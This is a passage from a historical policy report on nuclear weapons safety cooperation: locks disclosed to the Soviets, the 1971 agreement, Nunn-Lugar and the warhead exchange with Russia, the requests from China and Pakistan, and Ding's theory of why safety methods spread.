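In 1961, before NSAM 160, the *Saturday Evening Post*, a popular American weekly, published an article that mentioned the idea of locking nuclear weapons. Any Soviet diplomat in Washington could have bought a copy, but the article did not show that the American government had adopted the idea or wanted Moscow to do the same.

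In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel and a friend of Schelling, described the locks in a speech to an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He presented them as one of the steps the United States was taking to reduce the danger of an unintended war. Speaking in public let the government inform Moscow without opening a negotiation or asking for anything in return. Congress and the American press also heard the same thing as the Soviet government, so nobody could later accuse the department of secretly helping Moscow.

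Americans and Soviets discussed the locks more directly in 1963, at a Pugwash conference of scientists from both sides of the Cold War and at another meeting in Chicago. There, scientists with ties to their governments could answer questions and explain why the locks were useful, while both governments could say that the conversations were private. It is uncertain how much the Soviet participants learned or whom they told at home.

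The Americans shared the idea that a government could separate possession of a weapon from the ability to fire it by putting a coded switch in the arming circuit and keeping the code elsewhere. They also conveyed that the United States thought this practical enough to pay for. They did not hand over circuit diagrams, components or the methods that protected the lock from tampering.

There was a good technical reason to share only the concept of the locks. Bellovin argues that in a well-designed lock the vital secret is the code, so an enemy who takes the device apart still cannot learn how to arm the weapon. The locks of 1963 did not meet that standard because they relied partly on concealment. Their designs would have helped a Soviet unit that captured an American weapon in Germany, and would have been even more useful to a country or group with no nuclear weapons of its own. Sharing only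 the concept avoided this risk. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose explanation a later section discusses, has argued that these devices were easy to share because they were simple.

### The deliberation in Washington

The Cuban missile crisis took place in October 1962, between Kennedy's order and McNaughton's speech. During the crisis, the United States put Strategic Air Command, which controlled its long-range bombers and missiles, on Defcon 2, an alert level that meant readiness for war. A Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba against Moscow's wishes, and he could have done far more harm with an unlocked nuclear weapon.

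The crisis also made it easier to propose joint measures. On December 12, 1962, the United States submitted a paper to the disarmament talks in Geneva that urged several steps to reduce the risk of war, including a direct communications link between capitals. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* traces the hotline between Washington and Moscow to this paper. McNaughton's speech came the same month and was part of the same effort, though a country can install locks without the other's cooperation, which a hotline requires.

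The Defense Department judged that Soviet knowledge of the locks would serve American security. The locks fit this report's argument unusually well because, if installed on Soviet missiles, they would make Americans safer from rogue Soviet officers without making a deliberate attack more effective.

Officials also worried about the reaction at home. Being called soft on communism was still damaging, and critics could easily attack the government for volunteering help with the enemy's nuclear weapons, without having to show that the information was dangerous. This concern favored a modest disclosure in a public speech over anything resembling technical assistance, and it probably did as much as the technical risk to keep designs out of the discussion.

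### The full-alert objection

The most interesting objection was that locks could make Soviet forces more dangerous to the United States in a crisis. A government that does not fully trust its officers, or that fears a weapon will be stolen or captured, has reason to keep warheads in storage and missiles unready, even in a crisis. Locks would remove that reason, so Moscow could bring its whole force to full alert, and the United States would face more weapons that could be launched sooner.

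This is a case of risk compensation, which became famous a decade later through the economist Sam Peltzman's work on car safety. In 1975 Peltzman studied the equipment, such as seat belts, that the American government had begun to require in new cars. He estimated how many people would have died on the roads without the rules and found that about as many had died with them. Car occupants seemed to be safer, but there were more accidents and more pedestrians died. He suggested that better-protected drivers took more risks. Later researchers have generally found a smaller effect, with safer cars still saving lives overall.

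Peltzman's pedestrians are the closest parallel to a nuclear rival. The seat belt protects the driver, who also chooses how fast to go, while pedestrians bear part of the added danger. Likewise, the Soviet Union would decide how many missiles to make ready, and Americans would bear part of the risk.

Whether Soviet locks would help or hurt the United States depends first on how much a lock reduces the danger from each weapon and how many more weapons Moscow readies because of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Moscow has 100 missiles and without locks would ready only 20 in a crisis, each with one chance in 10,000 of an unauthorized launch. The total risk is about 0.2 percent. If locks cut the risk per missile to one in 100,000 and Moscow readies all 100, the total falls to 0.1 percent. If they only halve the risk per missile, the total rises to 0.5 percent. Because five times as many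 missiles are on alert, locks must cut the risk per missile by more than a factor of five for the United States to gain.

That calculation covers only unauthorized launches. A Soviet leader who mistook a false alarm for an attack could order a launch with the proper codes, and the locks would not prevent it. A full alert might also start the kind of spiral Schelling described, though the danger is smaller if the alert mainly makes the force harder to destroy, for instance by sending submarines to sea.

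The objection also assumes that fear of unauthorized use kept Soviet alert levels low, which is doubtful for long-range missiles in the early 1960s. The American Prospect (1994) cites a 1961 American intelligence estimate that found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, all on low alert at a test site. Those early missiles took hours to prepare, and a lock would not have shortened that time. Putting all four on higher alert would also have changed little. The objection became more serious as the Soviet force grew to more than a thousand such missiles by about 1970.

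American behavior is evidence for both sides. The United States went to Defcon 2 in 1962 with hardly any locks on its long-range weapons, so a government can order a very high alert without them. But Bellovin reports that the American generals who had resisted PALs came to accept them because locks let them move short-range nuclear weapons close to the front without the risk that the Soviets would capture and use them. The objection was that Moscow would respond to locks in the same way.

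The objection was therefore sound in principle, but it applied mainly to short-range weapons near a border, where fear of capture limited what commanders could do. For long-range missiles, the more likely constraints were technology and the leaders' reluctance to provoke a war. Testing this directly on the Soviet side would require knowing which weapons had locks, when they received them, and how ready they were in later crises.

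### Whether the Soviet Union adopted locks

Accounts of Soviet practice conflict. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote that the Soviets never had PALs and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people." Bellovin, who draws on Reed's account, describes a system in which the military, the KGB (the Soviet security service) and a political officer all had to agree. He adds that the United States offered the Soviets the technology in 1971 and that they declined it.

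General Anatoli Gribkov, who helped plan the Soviet deployment to Cuba, implied in a 1994 book that Soviet forces did have technical controls at some point. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied Soviet command arrangements, described a system in which missile crews could not launch without codes held by the General Staff in Moscow. Such a system blocks the launch of a missile rather than the arming of its warhead, but it serves much the same purpose.

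These accounts may be compatible. The Soviet government could have declined an American device and built its own, and it could have kept its human watchers after adding codes. Reed and Blair may also have been describing different weapons or different decades. The Soviet Union probably came to use coded controls on at least some of its long-range missiles, but the evidence for American-style locks inside its warheads is much weaker.

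Showing that the American disclosures caused any of this is harder still. Even if the Soviet controls came later, that proves little, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want central control. The Communist Party had worried about the loyalty of its generals since long before it had nuclear weapons. A coded switch is also a simple idea that Soviet engineers could have reached without help. The strongest evidence of influence would be a Soviet document from the 1960s that cited McNaughton's speech or the 1963 conversations as a reason for building such controls, but no such document has become public.

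The American record is also incomplete, consisting largely of partly redacted memos, short archive descriptions and participants' recollections. This matters because later writers cite the episode with some confidence. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), for example, refers to American "cooperation with the Soviet Union" on PALs as a precedent. "Cooperation" only loosely describes a speech, some conversations and a declined offer.

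Even so, the decision to share the concept can be defended without proof that it worked. In the earlier formula for net gain, the cost of helping was close to zero, apart from the possible effect on Soviet alerts, so even a small chance that the speech led Moscow to install controls a few years sooner would justify it. With the same uncertainty, sharing something expensive or sensitive would be hard to justify.

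### The 1971 agreement

On September 30, 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union formalized their common interest in controlled weapons by signing the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. The preamble refers to the devastation that nuclear war would cause for all mankind. In the first article, each side undertakes to maintain and improve its arrangements "to guard against the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons under its control."

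The article lets each government decide which improvements are necessary, and it covers both organizational and technical arrangements, so an American lock and a Soviet political officer could both satisfy it. Neither side had to describe its safeguards or let the other inspect them. This makes the duty almost impossible to enforce, but it allowed the two governments to accept it without revealing how they commanded their forces, information an enemy could use to plan an attack.

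The notification duties are more specific. If an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, each side must tell the other at once. The owner of the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. This second duty makes the message more believable, because a government that had fired deliberately might claim an accident but would hardly try to destroy its own missile in flight.

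Each side must also notify the other when its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if this could create a risk of war. A government whose radar showed a strange signal, such as the flock of birds in the earlier example, could ask about it before acting. Each side must give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other, so that a test isn't mistaken for the start of an attack.

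The governments agreed to use the hotline for urgent messages "in situations requiring prompt clarification," according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary. The same day, they signed a separate agreement to improve the hotline. All these duties are confidence-building measures. They work only if the receiving government believes the message and the sending government knows what its own forces have done.

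Other pairs of states found the model useful. In letters exchanged on July 16, 1976, France and the Soviet Union made an agreement on preventing the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The American Society of International Law published the letters as *France-Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1977). France had reason to worry about control of its weapons. During a revolt by generals against President de Gaulle, the French government had ordered a nuclear device in Algeria set off so that the rebels could not seize it.

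The United States and the Soviet Union later reaffirmed their 1971 obligations in an agreement to notify each other of missile launches, whose text Russian Life (2009) reproduces. Under the agreement, these notices go through the permanent risk reduction centers that the two countries agreed to set up in 1987, so routine warnings no longer depend on a line reserved for emergencies.

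## Warhead security work with Russia, from 1991

The 1971 agreement left each government to guard its own nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range weapons were in four countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Unclassified estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about 40,000 warheads in 1990, according to a former American program official's account for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

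American officials worried that warheads would go missing on the way back to Russia, or that thieves would take plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the key materials in a nuclear weapon, from poorly guarded laboratories and factories. The people who built the weapons were another concern. Kosminsky (1992), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*, warned that thousands of scientists, technicians and officials faced deep funding cuts and, in many cases, unemployment.

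Deterrence was supposed to work on Soviet leaders because they had a country to lose. A smuggler or terrorist group with a Soviet warhead might not, so the surest way to protect an American city was to keep the warhead in its bunker. Russia also had reasons to worry. Olga Vorontsova, who worked at the weapons laboratory in Sarov, recalls in Doomed to Cooperate's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023) that a terrorist working inside the nuclear complex had been "absolutely unthinkable in the Soviet Union." The Soviet system had relied heavily on people watching one another, which is less reliable when those people aren't being paid.

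### What Nunn-Lugar paid for

In November 1991 Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on helping the Soviet Union transport, store and dismantle its weapons. The program that followed, Cooperative Threat Reduction, is better known as Nunn-Lugar, after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

The first help the Russians accepted was armored blankets to cover warheads leaving Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan by train. A photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* shows American engineers at a firing range in May 1992, pointing out to a Russian delegation where a blanket had stopped a bullet. The last strategic warheads left the three countries in 1996. Much more money went to cutting up missiles, bombers and submarines, and the program later expanded to biological laboratories.

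The Defense Department spent several billion dollars on this work over two decades. Lugar's office kept a public tally, which by 2013 listed more than 7,500 strategic warheads deactivated and more than 900 intercontinental missiles destroyed. "Deactivated" meant that a warhead had come off its missile or bomber, and the Americans did not watch Russia take the warheads apart. Russia would eventually have retired many of the missiles anyway because they were old, so the tally does not show how many of these reductions depended on the program.

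By the late 1990s, a separate US Department of Energy effort to protect and account for nuclear material had reached more than 50 sites in the former Soviet Union. Protection meant fences, sensors and better locks. Accounting was harder because, although guards can count warheads, staff have to measure the plutonium in a factory, where some of it is in pipes, scrap and half-finished parts. If a thief takes a few grams at a time, the loss may fall within the measurement error.

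The results are difficult to judge. The Moscow Times (2013) lists seizures of weapons-grade material outside authorized control in 2003, 2006, 2010 and 2011, including cases in Georgia and Moldova. None involved enough for a weapon, but many of the sellers claimed to have more. The seizures show that material had leaked, though this could have happened years before the new fences went up. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* concludes that Russian security did improve, and credits both Russia's independent efforts and the joint work.

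### Keeping count of the warheads

The most sensitive American help went to the 12th Main Directorate of the Russian defense ministry, which has custody of the country's warheads. Talks began in April 1995. The directorate first accepted 50 kilometers of triple-layered fencing with sensors, but insisted on installing the fences itself so that no American would see the sites.

The next subject was the warhead inventory. A paper "passport" accompanied each warhead throughout its life and recorded every movement, repair and change of custody. Storage sites faxed their figures to headquarters, and the directorate estimated that checking the whole stockpile would take two to three weeks. If a terrorist group had claimed to hold a Russian warhead, Moscow would have needed that long to disprove the claim.

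In 1995 the Americans set up computers in Moscow to imitate a control center and several storage sites. They filled the database with unclassified historical information about Russian sites, so the directorate could see how the system worked without giving the Americans any real records. The Russians were interested, but feared that the software, made by the American company Oracle, might contain a hidden way for the United States to track their warheads.

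After weeks of negotiation, Oracle let Russian experts read its code in a sealed room at its California headquarters, where they could not bring electronics or even pen and paper. The Russian defense ministry also x-rayed the hardware. The program then paid for shielding in the walls of the server rooms so that nobody outside, including American intelligence agencies, could pick up signals from the machines. That lost chance to spy is part of C, the cost of helping, in the formula for net gain. The loss may have been modest, because American export law barred the program from sharing the classified shielding standard, and the Russians received the best commercial product instead.

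The finished system covered 42 sites and cost the United States about $115 million. Staff still recorded each action by hand, then entered it into a computer that logged every keystroke. The system also tracked empty containers, since a thief could use one to pretend to have a warhead. The directorate reported that it could now audit the whole inventory within a couple of hours. The Americans could not check this in operation because the Russians did not let them into the Moscow command center once it was built.

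The Pentagon would not help Russia manage warheads that were ready for use. Before the system expanded to 11 bases of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles, officials in Washington required an extensive analysis to show that it would serve only the storage bunkers there. They were trying to help with security without adding to Russia's ability to fight. The separation was imperfect because it depended on Russian assurances and because a stored warhead can go back on a missile.

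### The 1988 experiment

Before the Soviet collapse, American and Soviet weapons scientists had begun learning to work together without revealing secrets. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured the force of a nuclear test on the other's territory, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, to find out whether they could verify a limit on the size of tests. The shock wave from each explosion crushed a cable buried near the bomb, starting at the near end, and instruments recorded how quickly the cable grew shorter, which depends on the force of the explosion.

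Soviet scientists worried that the cable would also pick up the bomb's electromagnetic pulse and reveal something sensitive. They had difficulty explaining this worry, since saying what was sensitive about the pulse might give away the secret. Evgeny Avrorin, a leading scientist at the weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk, remembers that the two sides agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the pulse. The Americans could still measure the size of the explosion without it.

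Avrorin says in Doomed to Cooperate that the trust gained in these tests determined everything that followed. His colleague Rodion Voznyuk thought at the time that the experiment was a one-off and that its importance would fade. He credits the American secretary of state's visit to Snezhinsk in February 1992, and the exchange visits by laboratory directors that followed, as much as the experiment.

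### The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange

In December 1992, on the sidelines of a meeting at the Los Alamos laboratory, Russian specialists told the Americans that some problems might slow the dismantling of Russian warheads. A serious accident at a Russian dismantling plant would have killed mostly Russians, but the United States had an indirect interest in preventing one because it could have stopped the work and left more warheads for someone to steal.

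The US government was slow to respond, so the American laboratories began with seminars and small contracts of their own. By the end of September 1993 they had 40 projects with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 altogether. The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement in December 1994, and it took effect the following June.

The engineers discussed how to protect weapons from lightning, how to build containers that would survive a crash or fire, and how to respond to an accident. They also compared ways of guarding against insiders. After a wildfire reached Los Alamos in 2000, its staff ran seminars on fires near nuclear facilities. Any nuclear state faces these hazards, and most of them come from outside the warhead, so neither side had to describe what was inside.

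Vorontsova recalls sorting information into what the two sides could never exchange, what American and Russian specialists could share only with each other, and what anyone in the world could know. The exchange dealt mainly with the second category. When the veteran designer Arkady Brish went to lecture at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, his minister told him to explain the broad approach but leave out the details. On the American side, the State and Commerce departments blocked a transfer of fast computers that Russian officials believed the US energy secretary had promised them.

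A workshop at Sarov in June 2000 shows how one country could help another with a warhead that the helper knew little about. High explosive sometimes sticks so firmly to other warhead parts that removing it is dangerous. Scientists from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory described dissolving it in American warheads with dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent. A Russian specialist said that the United States "has given us a gift." The Russians could test the solvent on their own explosives without telling the Americans what those were made of.

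Such hints reveal a little. The Americans disclosed that the solvent worked on some of their explosives, and the Russian reaction suggested that Russia had the same problem. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* quotes a Russian engineer at the workshop as saying that "nuclear weapons stink when taken apart." Someone who had dismantled weapons would presumably have recognized the smell, but the remark would not help anyone build a bomb.

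Some of the specialists' knowledge was tacit, meaning that people learn it by working together and cannot fully write it down. An American official asked Lev Ryabev, Russia's deputy atomic energy minister, what worried him most about maintaining warheads without nuclear tests. Ryabev answered, "People." He explained that small changes build up in weapons over time, and that staff who had never designed or tested one would not be able to judge the danger. Tacit knowledge is central to Jeffrey Ding's theory of how safety methods spread, which the next section covers.

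### Monitoring the containers

The largest joint engineering project of the exchange concerned containers for stored warheads. It began with the Advanced Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS), which Russian institutes and companies developed with support from Sandia. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, describes the building in southern Moscow where AMIS was tested from December 1999. The building imitated a military storage site but was unclassified, so Americans could walk around it.

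In the test, a truck brought in a container and a crane lifted it off. In the next room, staff inspected the container, confirmed what it held, attached a monitoring device and added it to the inventory. They then moved it to a vault and locked the door. The device reported the container's status at regular intervals to an alarm station in the building and to an office about 15 kilometers away. A guard would learn of tampering without entering the vault.

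Sandia had developed a similar system, called T-1. Each laboratory sent its system to the other for testing, and both worked. This let the Russians check the American equipment against their own design.

In the next project, called TOBOS after the Russian for "technologies for ensuring the safety of hazardous systems," engineers tested versions of AMIS for storage buildings, road vehicles and trains at a defense ministry research center in the north of Saint Petersburg. According to Andrey Sviridov, one of the Russian engineers, the ministry later began using some of the technologies at its facilities. He believes TOBOS was the only project in the exchange in which both countries' military agencies took an active part alongside the laboratories. Their involvement probably helped it get beyond the demonstration stage. The laboratories also developed methods for confirming that a warhead had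 been dismantled, but neither government ever used them.

### Whether the aid paid for new weapons

Critics in the United States objected that Russia could spend the money it saved on new weapons. Congress had anticipated this problem and required the president to certify, before sending aid, that the recipient was committed to investing substantially in dismantling its own weapons and to forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs. But a government can break such a commitment, and opinions differ about which defense needs are legitimate.

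How much the aid helped Russian weapons programs depends on what Russia would have done without it. Let s be the share of the aided work that Russia would otherwise have paid for, and m the share of the freed money that it spends on weapons. Then

extra weapons spending = aid × s × m

As a made-up example, suppose the aid is $100 million. If Russia would have paid for 20 percent of the work itself and spends a quarter of the savings on weapons, its weapons spending rises by $5 million. If it would have paid for 80 percent and spends half the savings on weapons, the increase is $40 million. In the second case, most of the security work would have happened without the aid, so the United States also gets less protection for its money.

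In the 1990s, American aid probably freed little Russian money for weapons. Under the exchange agreement, Russia was supposed to pay part of the costs, but Vorontsova recalls that it could not afford to, though her laboratory paid for some projects itself. Much of the aid also came as goods, such as fences and containers, that Russia could not easily turn into missiles. The aid did not stop modernization, since Russia deployed a new intercontinental missile, the Topol-M, in 1997 while still receiving American help. But Russia's largest rearmament program began after 2010, when oil revenue had restored the budget and American aid was small by comparison.

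By then s had probably risen, because a richer Russian government could afford to guard its own warheads. The criticism was weak when Congress first debated the program, but it grew stronger as s rose.

The laboratory contracts are harder to defend on these grounds, because they supported the people who designed Russia's weapons. Ryabev said that joint work on computing and physics had a positive effect on the scientists who maintained Russian warheads. The American government accepted this effect, and a 1996 presidential directive aimed to sustain the scientific competence of those responsible for both countries' stockpiles. The United States wanted a ban on nuclear tests, which Russia would be more likely to respect if its scientists could vouch for the weapons without testing them. It also wanted those scientists to stay in Russia. For these reasons, it knowingly gave Russia more confidence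 in its arsenal.

### How the cooperation ended

When the two governments renewed the exchange in 2000, they added warhead dismantling to its scope, in wording that Paul White of Los Alamos calls deliberately ambiguous. The program gained more money and laboratories that did not design weapons, and its work moved toward arms control. Several American participants say in Doomed to Cooperate that it had lost its focus on safety and security. The new topics were also closer to secret information. For example, Russian scientists wanted to model dismantling on computers, but their authorities refused.

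In 2003 Russian officials told their scientists to sign no new contracts, and the agreement expired in 2005. The two sides then argued over legal liability and intellectual property until 2008 without restoring a basis for new work. Sandia had closed its remaining projects by 2009. Participants disagree about whether Russian secrecy or American legal demands did more to end the exchange.

The Nunn-Lugar agreement with Russia expired in 2013. A narrower arrangement let some work on nuclear material continue, but Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and late that year it told the United States it would refuse most further help guarding the material. In October 2025 Russia formally withdrew from an agreement under which each country was to dispose of 34 tons of plutonium. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

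By then, no public program had replaced the old warhead security programs. Russia still had equipment and procedures from the joint years, but foreign software and sensors need maintenance, and Americans could no longer check the equipment's condition. The 1971 agreement has no end date, so it still required both countries to guard against unauthorized use and report dangerous incidents. David Nokes and Paul White, two of the American founders of the exchange, regretted that younger specialists had no similar way to meet. Even if the two governments quickly signed a new agreement, their engineers might need years to learn what they could safely tell one another.

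### A rival at its weakest

The United States was helping a rival that badly needed the money. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Paid Russian Scientists to Write Soviet Arms History* reported that about 200 scientists produced a 2,000-page account of 715 Soviet nuclear tests for $288,501, or roughly $1,400 per scientist. The account apparently gave the Americans valuable information about Soviet military and scientific procedures, which the Soviet government of 1980 would hardly have sold. In *A Conversation with Lev Dmitrievich Ryabev* (Hecker, 2023), Ryabev told Hecker, a former Los Alamos director, that the only alternative to cooperation was more tension and another arms race, which Russia could not manage.

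Russia's weakness also made it easier for the United States to decide to help. The chance of a warhead being stolen was high, fences and containers could reduce it quickly, and Russia seemed unlikely to attack. A strong rival guards its weapons better and poses a greater deliberate threat, so the same help would achieve less and carry more risk. Such a rival would also have less reason to accept foreign equipment or admit foreigners to its bases.

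Poverty only partly explains the cooperation. In 1988, when the Soviet Union was still a superpower, it let Americans measure one of its nuclear tests in return for measuring one of theirs. President Putin personally supported the warhead inventory in 2001, and most of its sites were added later, while the Russian economy was growing. Yuri Barmakov, who directed a weapons institute in Moscow, admits that curiosity and money attracted his staff at first. He says the staff became more interested in the technical problems as the institute's finances improved, but by then the American side of the work was slowing down.

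One-way aid therefore seems to depend more on one side's weakness than a narrow exchange between equals does. Vorontsova believes the warhead exchange proved that sensitive cooperation is possible "in the absence of political friendship." The history only partly supports this. Relations were already improving in 1988, and the exchange began while the two presidents were meeting regularly and on good terms. It ended before the worst years of the new hostility.

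## Nuclear locks requested by China and Pakistan, 1990 to 2003

While American engineers were helping Russia guard its warheads, the US government refused to share coded locks with China and Pakistan, two other nuclear states that had asked about them. China was a potential adversary with a few hundred warheads. Pakistan was an uncertain ally. It took American aid and supported the war in Afghanistan after 2001, but parts of its security services kept their ties to the Taliban. Pakistan's case is weaker evidence about helping an enemy, but it shows what the US government did when theft seemed an urgent danger and the two countries only partly trusted each other.

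### The Chinese request

Writers usually date the Chinese request to the years just after the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. That May, General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. Other units obeyed in June, but the Communist Party's leaders had learned that a general might disobey them. The armed forces also held the country's nuclear missiles.

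Chinese interest in locks began earlier than that. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces it to a 1982 visit by Harold Agnew, who had described a prototype lock in 1961 and later directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Agnew toured Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. Department of Energy officials turned it down, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a refusal Agnew thought very short-sighted. Doubts about the army after 1989 therefore cannot have started China's interest in locks, though they may have made it more pressing.

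In June 1990 China let five Americans tour Lop Nur and other weapons sites, knowing that three of them worked in intelligence. One of the three, Danny Stillman of Los Alamos, received at least ten invitations to secret Chinese facilities between 1990 and 2001, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*. A helper can learn a good deal about a rival's forces from such visits, which offsets part of C, the cost of helping.

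### What the laboratories shared and withheld

In 1984, American laboratories began teaching Chinese specialists to account for nuclear material. By July 1994, five of them had completed long stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven, and they later built China's system for tracking its material. The help went to civilian institutes, not the weapons complex.

Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, went to Beijing in March 1994 partly to judge how secure Chinese nuclear material was. He found lax or nonexistent safety and security practices at the main civilian institute. In a paper for the Department of Energy that May, he and his colleagues concluded that China had designed its warheads mainly to be reliable and depended on strict procedures to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the explosive goes off at a single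 point, as it might when a bullet hits it. Hecker and his colleagues also suggested that Russia might already have helped China with locks.

After a second visit in October, Hecker proposed joint work on basic science, converting defense laboratories to civilian use, controlling nuclear material, and weapons safety. His hosts had shown particular interest in weapons safety. The State Department approved only a narrow program on nonproliferation and safeguards. Officials from six agencies oversaw the contacts, and many in Washington worried about espionage and Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea.

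The program ran five major workshops in its first two years. Its main event was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how to combine guards, sensors and accounting methods into one system for protecting nuclear material. The United States withheld locks, as well as the environmental sensing devices that keep a warhead from arming until it has gone through the acceleration or other conditions of a real flight.

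This division matched a technical difference fairly closely. An engineer can design a fence or an inventory system for a building without knowing how the warheads inside are designed. Locks and sensing devices connect to the arming circuits, so a state that helps install them has to learn about the recipient's warhead design or reveal something about its own.

It was also hard to tell safety work from weapons development. Chinese scientists told Hecker in October 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests for safety improvements. According to later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, a test China carried out that same week proved the principles of a new generation of warheads, which would eventually let it put several on one missile. A test in July 1996 did demonstrate a safer explosive. If the American government had helped with safety in those years, it might have helped with weapons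 development too.

### The Cox report

In 1998 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox began investigating Loral and Hughes, two American companies whose satellites China had launched on its own rockets. Critics said that Loral's advice had made the rockets, and by extension Chinese missiles, more reliable. The case resembles the targeting software discussed earlier, because help that prevents launch failures also makes a deliberate launch more likely to succeed.

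That October the committee turned to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China held secret information about the W88, a modern American submarine warhead, and several others. The committee's public report of May 1999 concluded that China had stolen the designs.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence and agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it found no resulting change in China's deployed missiles. It also urged the government to assess laboratory contacts separately because they might have value for safety and for command and control. Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He has a stake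 in that judgment because he ran the laboratory for most of the period in question, but he does not deny that spying took place.

China then broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and Congress and American agencies strongly discouraged attempts to resume it. When Hecker tried in 2004, the general in charge of Chinese warhead research asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the American nuclear security agency could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial." The Cox report had also humiliated Chinese weapons scientists, whose relatives suspected them of copying American work.

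Civilian cooperation recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. They later set up a nuclear security training center outside Beijing, which opened in March 2016. Hecker believes that better practices spread from civilian institutes to the weapons complex, but he concedes that Americans cannot be sure how much the complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it.

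NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject (NTI 2026). On July 28 and 29, 2026, it held an unofficial dialogue at the center with a Chinese arms control association and the agency that runs the building. The experts discussed AI in nuclear security, new types of reactor, and rules against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. NTI reports that the delegations agreed that humans must remain in the loop when AI is used in nuclear facilities. The published themes did not include the control of warheads.

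Russian and Chinese weapons institutes have worked together since the early 1990s, mainly on the science behind warheads and much less on warhead security. The American withdrawal therefore did little to isolate the Chinese program, but it ended most of the American effort to make that program safer.

### Aid to Pakistan

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, two weeks after India did. American officials feared a war between the two countries, and in 1999 Indian and Pakistani troops fought in the mountains near Kargil. That October, General Pervez Musharraf seized power in a coup, and Pakistan's new arsenal came under his government's control.

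After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the main fear was that someone would steal a Pakistani warhead or get one with help from insiders. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan weeks before the attacks. In December 2003, plotters who included air force personnel twice tried to kill Musharraf. Sympathizers inside the armed forces might let a group into a warhead store without a fight.

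The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million over six years on securing Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, radiation detectors, training in the United States and a training center in Pakistan that was behind schedule. Pakistan would not show the Americans where its weapons were, so they could not confirm how it used much of the equipment.

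The Bush administration considered adding PALs and decided against it. Some officials thought Pakistan's arsenal was so vulnerable that it should have them, but others feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, and government lawyers worried about the NPT. Pakistani officials also objected that a supplied device might contain a hidden switch. They have since said that their warheads carry Pakistani-designed code locks, though outsiders cannot check this.

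Pakistan's statement matters for premise 4 of the argument, that the recipient will adopt safety measures sooner, or apply them better, with help. If Pakistan built adequate locks within a few years, the refusal added to the risk for the United States only during those years. If the locks are easy to bypass, or exist only on some weapons, the refusal added more risk than that.

### Ding's explanation

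In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why experienced nuclear states have only sometimes shared safety methods, though they seem to have every reason to. He compares four American decisions, using archives and 20 interviews.

His answer begins with the complexity of the technology. An engineer who hears about a simple coded switch can work out how to build one, but a modern lock has to fit a particular warhead, survive heat and vibration, resist tampering, and open every time it receives the right code. Much of what engineers know about this is tacit, so they can pass it on only through long contact, and they must trust each other not to use that contact for spying. Without that trust, complex methods do not spread, even if both governments would benefit.

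| Case | Technology | Ties between engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Concept of a simple lock | Few | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Complex locks and sensing devices | Growing, then broken off | Withheld |
| Russia, from 1994 | Complex warhead safety and security methods | Strong | Shared |
| Pakistan, 1998 to 2003 | Complex locks | Few | Withheld |

The Russian case supports the theory best, because the trust from the joint tests of 1988 came before the warhead exchange.

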